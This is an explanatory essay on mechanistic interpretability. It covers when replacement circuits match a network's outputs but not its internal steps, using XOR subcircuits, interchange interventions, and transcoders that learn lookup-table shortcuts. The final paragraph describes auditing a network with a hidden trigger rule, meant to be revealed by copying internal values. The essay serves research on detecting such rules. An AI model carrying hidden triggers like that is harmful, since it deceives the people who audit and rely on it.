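A replacement whose outputs match the original network's may still reach them by different steps. Some formulas are short enough to show when a test can detect this. For example, *x* + *y* − 2*xy* and |*x* − *y*| both compute XOR, the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

```
x      y      x + y − 2xy    |x − y|
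0      0      0              0
0      1      1              1
1      0      1              1
1      1      0              0
0.5    0.5    0.5            0
```

Someone who tested only zeros and ones would call the formulas equivalent, but the wider domain in the last row separates them. For inputs between 0 and 1, the formulas differ by twice the smaller input times (one minus the larger). This difference is zero whenever either input is 0 or 1, so testing (0, 0.3) or (0.7, 1) would not have distinguished the formulas either.

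The formulas (*x* + *y*)² and *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*² agree for all real numbers. Apart from rounding, no input-output test can separate them, however wide its domain. With *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, they work as follows:

```
squaring program:    (x + y)²         →   5²            =  25
expanded program:    x² + 2xy + y²    →   9 + 12 + 4    =  25
```

Like the two formulas for the cat score, the programs differ only in their steps. The expanded program never computes *x* + *y*.

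### Many perfect circuits in one tiny network

An explanation of how a trained network works is hard to check because we usually don't know the steps the network actually takes. The 2026 series "Which Circuit is it?", by the pseudonymous author unruly abstractions, avoids this problem by using networks so small that a program can try every candidate circuit. The networks have two inputs and two hidden layers of two to four neurons, and they learned logic gates such as XOR and AND.

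The candidates are subcircuits, made by keeping some of a network's neurons and connections and removing the rest. A network with three neurons in each hidden layer and one output has 18 connections. That allows 64 choices of neurons and at most 262,144 choices of connections, few enough to test all of them.

In a network that had learned XOR, several subsets of the neurons each gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many of these subcircuits did not contain one another, so they were not just larger and smaller versions of one circuit. Choosing the subcircuit with the fewest connections did not identify a single circuit, because some had the same number of connections in different arrangements.

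The next tests widened the domain by adding noise to the inputs and by multiplying them, so that (0, 1) became (0, 10). The two best subcircuits, numbers 34 and 44, were still too close to separate. In another network, which had learned XOR from almost noise-free inputs, the ranking depended on the test. Number 44 did better than number 47 on noisy inputs but worse far outside the training range. Some subcircuits did better than the full network on noisy inputs, which counts against them as copies of it, as it did for the pruned leopard circuits in AlexNet.

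This probably happened because the training examples had almost no noise, so they determined the network's behaviour at only four points and left it largely to chance everywhere else. There is therefore little reason to expect a subcircuit that matches the network at those points to match it elsewhere.

These experiments repeat a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues, who also studied tiny networks and logical functions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* cites their work as showing that several circuits within one network can produce the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one answer could fit at every stage of an explanation: which part of the network produces the outputs, what that part computes, which algorithm matches the network's internal causes, and where in the network that algorithm is.

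Changing values inside the network helps narrow the choice of circuit. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* altered neurons that a subcircuit shares with the full network and compared the effects on the two outputs. Subcircuit 34 followed the network a little more closely than subcircuit 44. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because these neurons' outputs level off, so those tests were less useful.

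The author also changed the values of neurons that the subcircuits leave out, which should make no difference if a subcircuit is the whole explanation. Ordinary values made little difference, but extreme ones broke every subcircuit. This is weaker evidence against the subcircuits than it may seem, because a neuron that is unimportant in normal use can still change the output if its value is extreme enough.

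*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a further test, which uses two runs of the network on different inputs. The test copied all of a subcircuit's values from one run into the other and checked whether the second run then gave the first run's answer. Several subcircuits passed perfectly. When the test copied the values outside the subcircuit instead, subcircuit 34 clearly did best, because the rest of the network had the least influence on its answer. But several ways of connecting subcircuit 34's neurons got the same score, so the test could identify the best set of neurons but not the connections between them.

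### Copying values from one run into another

Transplants like these are also the basis of causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for checking whether an algorithm describes a network. In their test, called an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then repeats the base run with one internal value copied from the source run. The researcher makes the matching change in the algorithm and checks whether the algorithm predicts the network's new output.

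Suppose the proposed explanation is "add the inputs, then square the sum". The base is (3, 2), with a sum of 5, and the source is (4, 3), with a sum of 7:

```
explanation:         replace the sum 5 with 7       →   7²            =  49
squaring program:    replace x + y = 5 with 7       →   7²            =  49
expanded program:    replace 2xy = 12 with 24       →   9 + 24 + 4    =  37
```

The squaring program passes the intervention test, but the expanded program fails if the researcher assumes that its middle term corresponds to the sum. The intervention therefore distinguishes two programs that no input-output test could tell apart.

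The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

```
IIA = pairs for which network and explanation agree after the copy
      / all base-source pairs tested
```

*PLOT* (2026) uses this definition, and what counts as agreement depends on the task. The score is a matter of degree because a perfect match is unlikely for networks that learned complex tasks, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out.

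*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that answers correctly on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but has an IIA of only 81.25 percent. The four combinations make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and the explanation has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 tests. The network and the explanation agree on 26 of them. By Goh's definition, the explanation would still be a perfect replacement for this network.

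The test's weak point is that someone has to decide which part of the network corresponds to each step of the explanation. In the expanded program, the researcher could have chosen the total of the three terms instead of the middle one. The total is the square of *x* + *y*, so for positive inputs it determines *x* + *y*. Copying the source's total gives 49, as the explanation predicts, and the output would also match the prediction for every other pair of positive inputs. The expanded program would then have a perfect IIA although it never adds *x* and *y*.

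With a trained network, researchers often have to search for the correspondence between its internal values and an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network that learned a task about whether objects are equal. Researchers could not tell from its weights whether it used the proposed algorithm, but the algorithm fit after they learned a reversible translation of the network's internal values.

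*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, such translations can map any network to any algorithm if they are flexible enough, so passing the test would not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, because they hypothesize that networks encode features linearly. The paper argues that without this restriction, there is no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

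The restriction helps but is not enough. The total in the expanded program is a plain sum of three values, so a linear method could find it. An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how freely the researchers searched for the correspondence. They could run the same search with an algorithm they know is wrong, much as Stanton and colleagues compared a student with a teacher it had never learned from. If the wrong algorithm scores nearly as well, the original score is weak evidence.

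### A transcoder that skips a step

Researchers who study language models have a similar problem with cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to the predicted outputs of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the usual training loss rewards these transcoders for leaving out steps. In a longer account of the work, which began as a one-week project, Georg Lange and colleagues describe a small network whose weights they set by hand, so that they knew its true steps. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*) from four inputs that are each 1 or −1:

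```
layer 0:   e = ReLU(a − b − 1)       f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
           g = ReLU(c − d − 1)       h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

layer 1:   i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. If *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so the final value *i* is 1 only in that case.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its layer-1 features was ever active. Eight layer-0 features served as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly to layer 1's output. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and the layer-1 transcoder read *e* to *h*, as the real network does.

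Changing an intermediate value shows the step that the lookup table leaves out. With *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, both *e* and *g* are 1, so *i* is 1. Setting *e* to 0 lowers the network's sum to 1, and *i* becomes 0. The lookup table would still give 1 because it gets *i* directly from the original inputs. Lange and colleagues point out that the real network stops working if the link between its layers is broken, so it needs the intermediate values.

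The sparsity penalty explains why the transcoder prefers the shortcut. Every additional active feature costs something, but a feature that is already active can write to more layers at little extra cost. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights taken together as one long list. If the weights for each layer have length 1, the lengths that enter the penalty are:

```
one feature that writes to N layers:        √N
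N features that write to one layer each:    N
```

For four layers, that is 2 compared with 4. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths separately for each layer, which would remove this discount, but they had not tried it when they wrote the post. A commenter who had tried something similar with Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

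Whether real language models have this problem is less certain. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In the attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the final answer came from the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used. With separate transcoders, the contribution grew steadily from layer to layer.

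Both results fit the theory, but they would also appear if the cross-layer transcoder were only merging chains of similar features, as intended. Merging moves activity towards the early layers even when no real step is missing. In the Gemma comparison, the two kinds of transcoder came from different developers, so some of the difference could be due to how each was trained.

The most detailed case is the MIT software license, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Separate transcoders show one group of features for forms of the word "sell" and another for present-tense verbs in lists. The verb features seem to be general. They were active on 11 of 20 newly written verb lists and on none of 20 control texts, and changing their strength made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same change also worked on a license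 the researchers had made up.

Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder to the verb features. Its graph suggests that the model simply looks up the memorised text, while the graph from separate transcoders suggests that the model relies largely on general grammar and adds a memorised correction. The two graphs would therefore lead to different predictions about how the model would continue an unfamiliar license.

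The experiments with changed strengths are good evidence that the verb features have an effect in Gemma, but they don't establish that the model needs them for the memorised text. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be right in this case, and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the separate transcoders. They also note that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible to build for the enormous variety of inputs a language model receives.

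Other methods may have the same weakness. Language models with mostly zero weights can be pruned to circuits that are unusually easy to read. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence that these circuits may not match the models' "true computations".

### A memorised data point

A transcoder can also use the wrong mechanism within a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU units per input are enough:

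```
|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)
```

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5 percent of it was a single repeated input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a new feature that detected this input and produced the whole output at once. The original layer has no such feature, because it processes this input like any other.

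The new feature lowers the sparsity penalty, which counts active features. For the repeated input, the faithful solution needs three active features and the memorised one needs only one. Olah found that this kind of memorisation occurred only when the input was repeated and training rewarded sparsity.

On the repeated input the outputs match, but they separate as soon as the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising feature has the strength ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs:

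```
input              original layer      memorising feature
(1, 1, 1)          (1, 1, 1)           (1, 1, 1)
(0.9, 1, 1)        (0.9, 1, 1)         (0.9, 0.9, 0.9)
```

In the original, lowering the first input affects only the first output. In the transcoder, it affects all three.

Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to each input. Adding this to the loss removed the memorising feature, but some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because some of these responses are probably side effects of packing many features into few neurons. He describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

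Olah also gives a reason why transcoders might not stray far from the original's method: they have to reproduce its signals after every layer. Two sorting programs that had to have the same numbers in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder reproduced the signals after both layers on every possible input and still skipped the connection between the layers.

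### Whether the steps matter if the outputs match

In a comment on Lange and colleagues' post, jacob_drori wrote that "faithfulness is really about OOD generalization", meaning behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution. The commenter considers an unfaithful circuit a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about such inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1.

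An input outside the normal 16 could distinguish the original network from a lookup table built from those 16. With *a* = 3, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the value of *e* is 3, so the original network outputs 2, even though *c* and *d* are equal and the logical answer is false. There is no obvious reason why the lookup table would make the same mistake.

Lange liked the suggestion but thought faithfulness requires more. Two models might multiply any numbers correctly, and so agree on every new input, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

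Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this stronger requirement explanatory faithfulness. An explanation meets it to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's at each layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. They use behavioural faithfulness for an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model.

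Taken literally, even this definition is too weak. Lange and colleagues' lookup table gives the right values at both layers for all 16 inputs, so it would count as fully faithful over that domain. Elsewhere in their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the explanation's causal structure to match the model's at every stage. The lookup table fails this condition because *i* depends on *e* to *h* in the real network but not in the table. The causal version is better, and interchange interventions are one way to test it.

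The commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to run the replacement, as long as the tests cover any unusual inputs the replacement might receive.

The same standard would even satisfy an auditor who only needed to know what the original will do, if someone had proved that the two models agree on every possible input. Either formula for the square of a sum, for example, can be used to predict the other's outputs exactly. But such proofs are rare for large networks, and simplified models that match their originals on familiar data can fail on new kinds of data. Without a proof, an auditor has to use the mechanism as evidence of what the original will do on untested inputs.

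Other questions are about the mechanism itself, and comparing outputs cannot answer them. Lange and colleagues mention two: whether a model calculates the answer to a mathematics problem or recalls it, and whether the reasoning it writes down reflects what it computed. An engineer who wants to edit the original also needs to know the mechanism, because instructions for changing *x* + *y* are useless in a program that never computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose, since a rough account may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee how it will behave.

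In the auditing game, testing the mechanism could reveal a rule that testing on ordinary photographs would not. Suppose the altered network has one internal value for dogs and another for cats, and the hidden rule makes it output "rifle" when both are high. The auditor could run the network on a photograph of a dog and replace its cat value with the one from a photograph of a cat. The network would then output "rifle", while a replacement without the rule would predict one of the animals. This would reveal the rule without a photograph of both animals, but only if the auditor chose the right values to copy.
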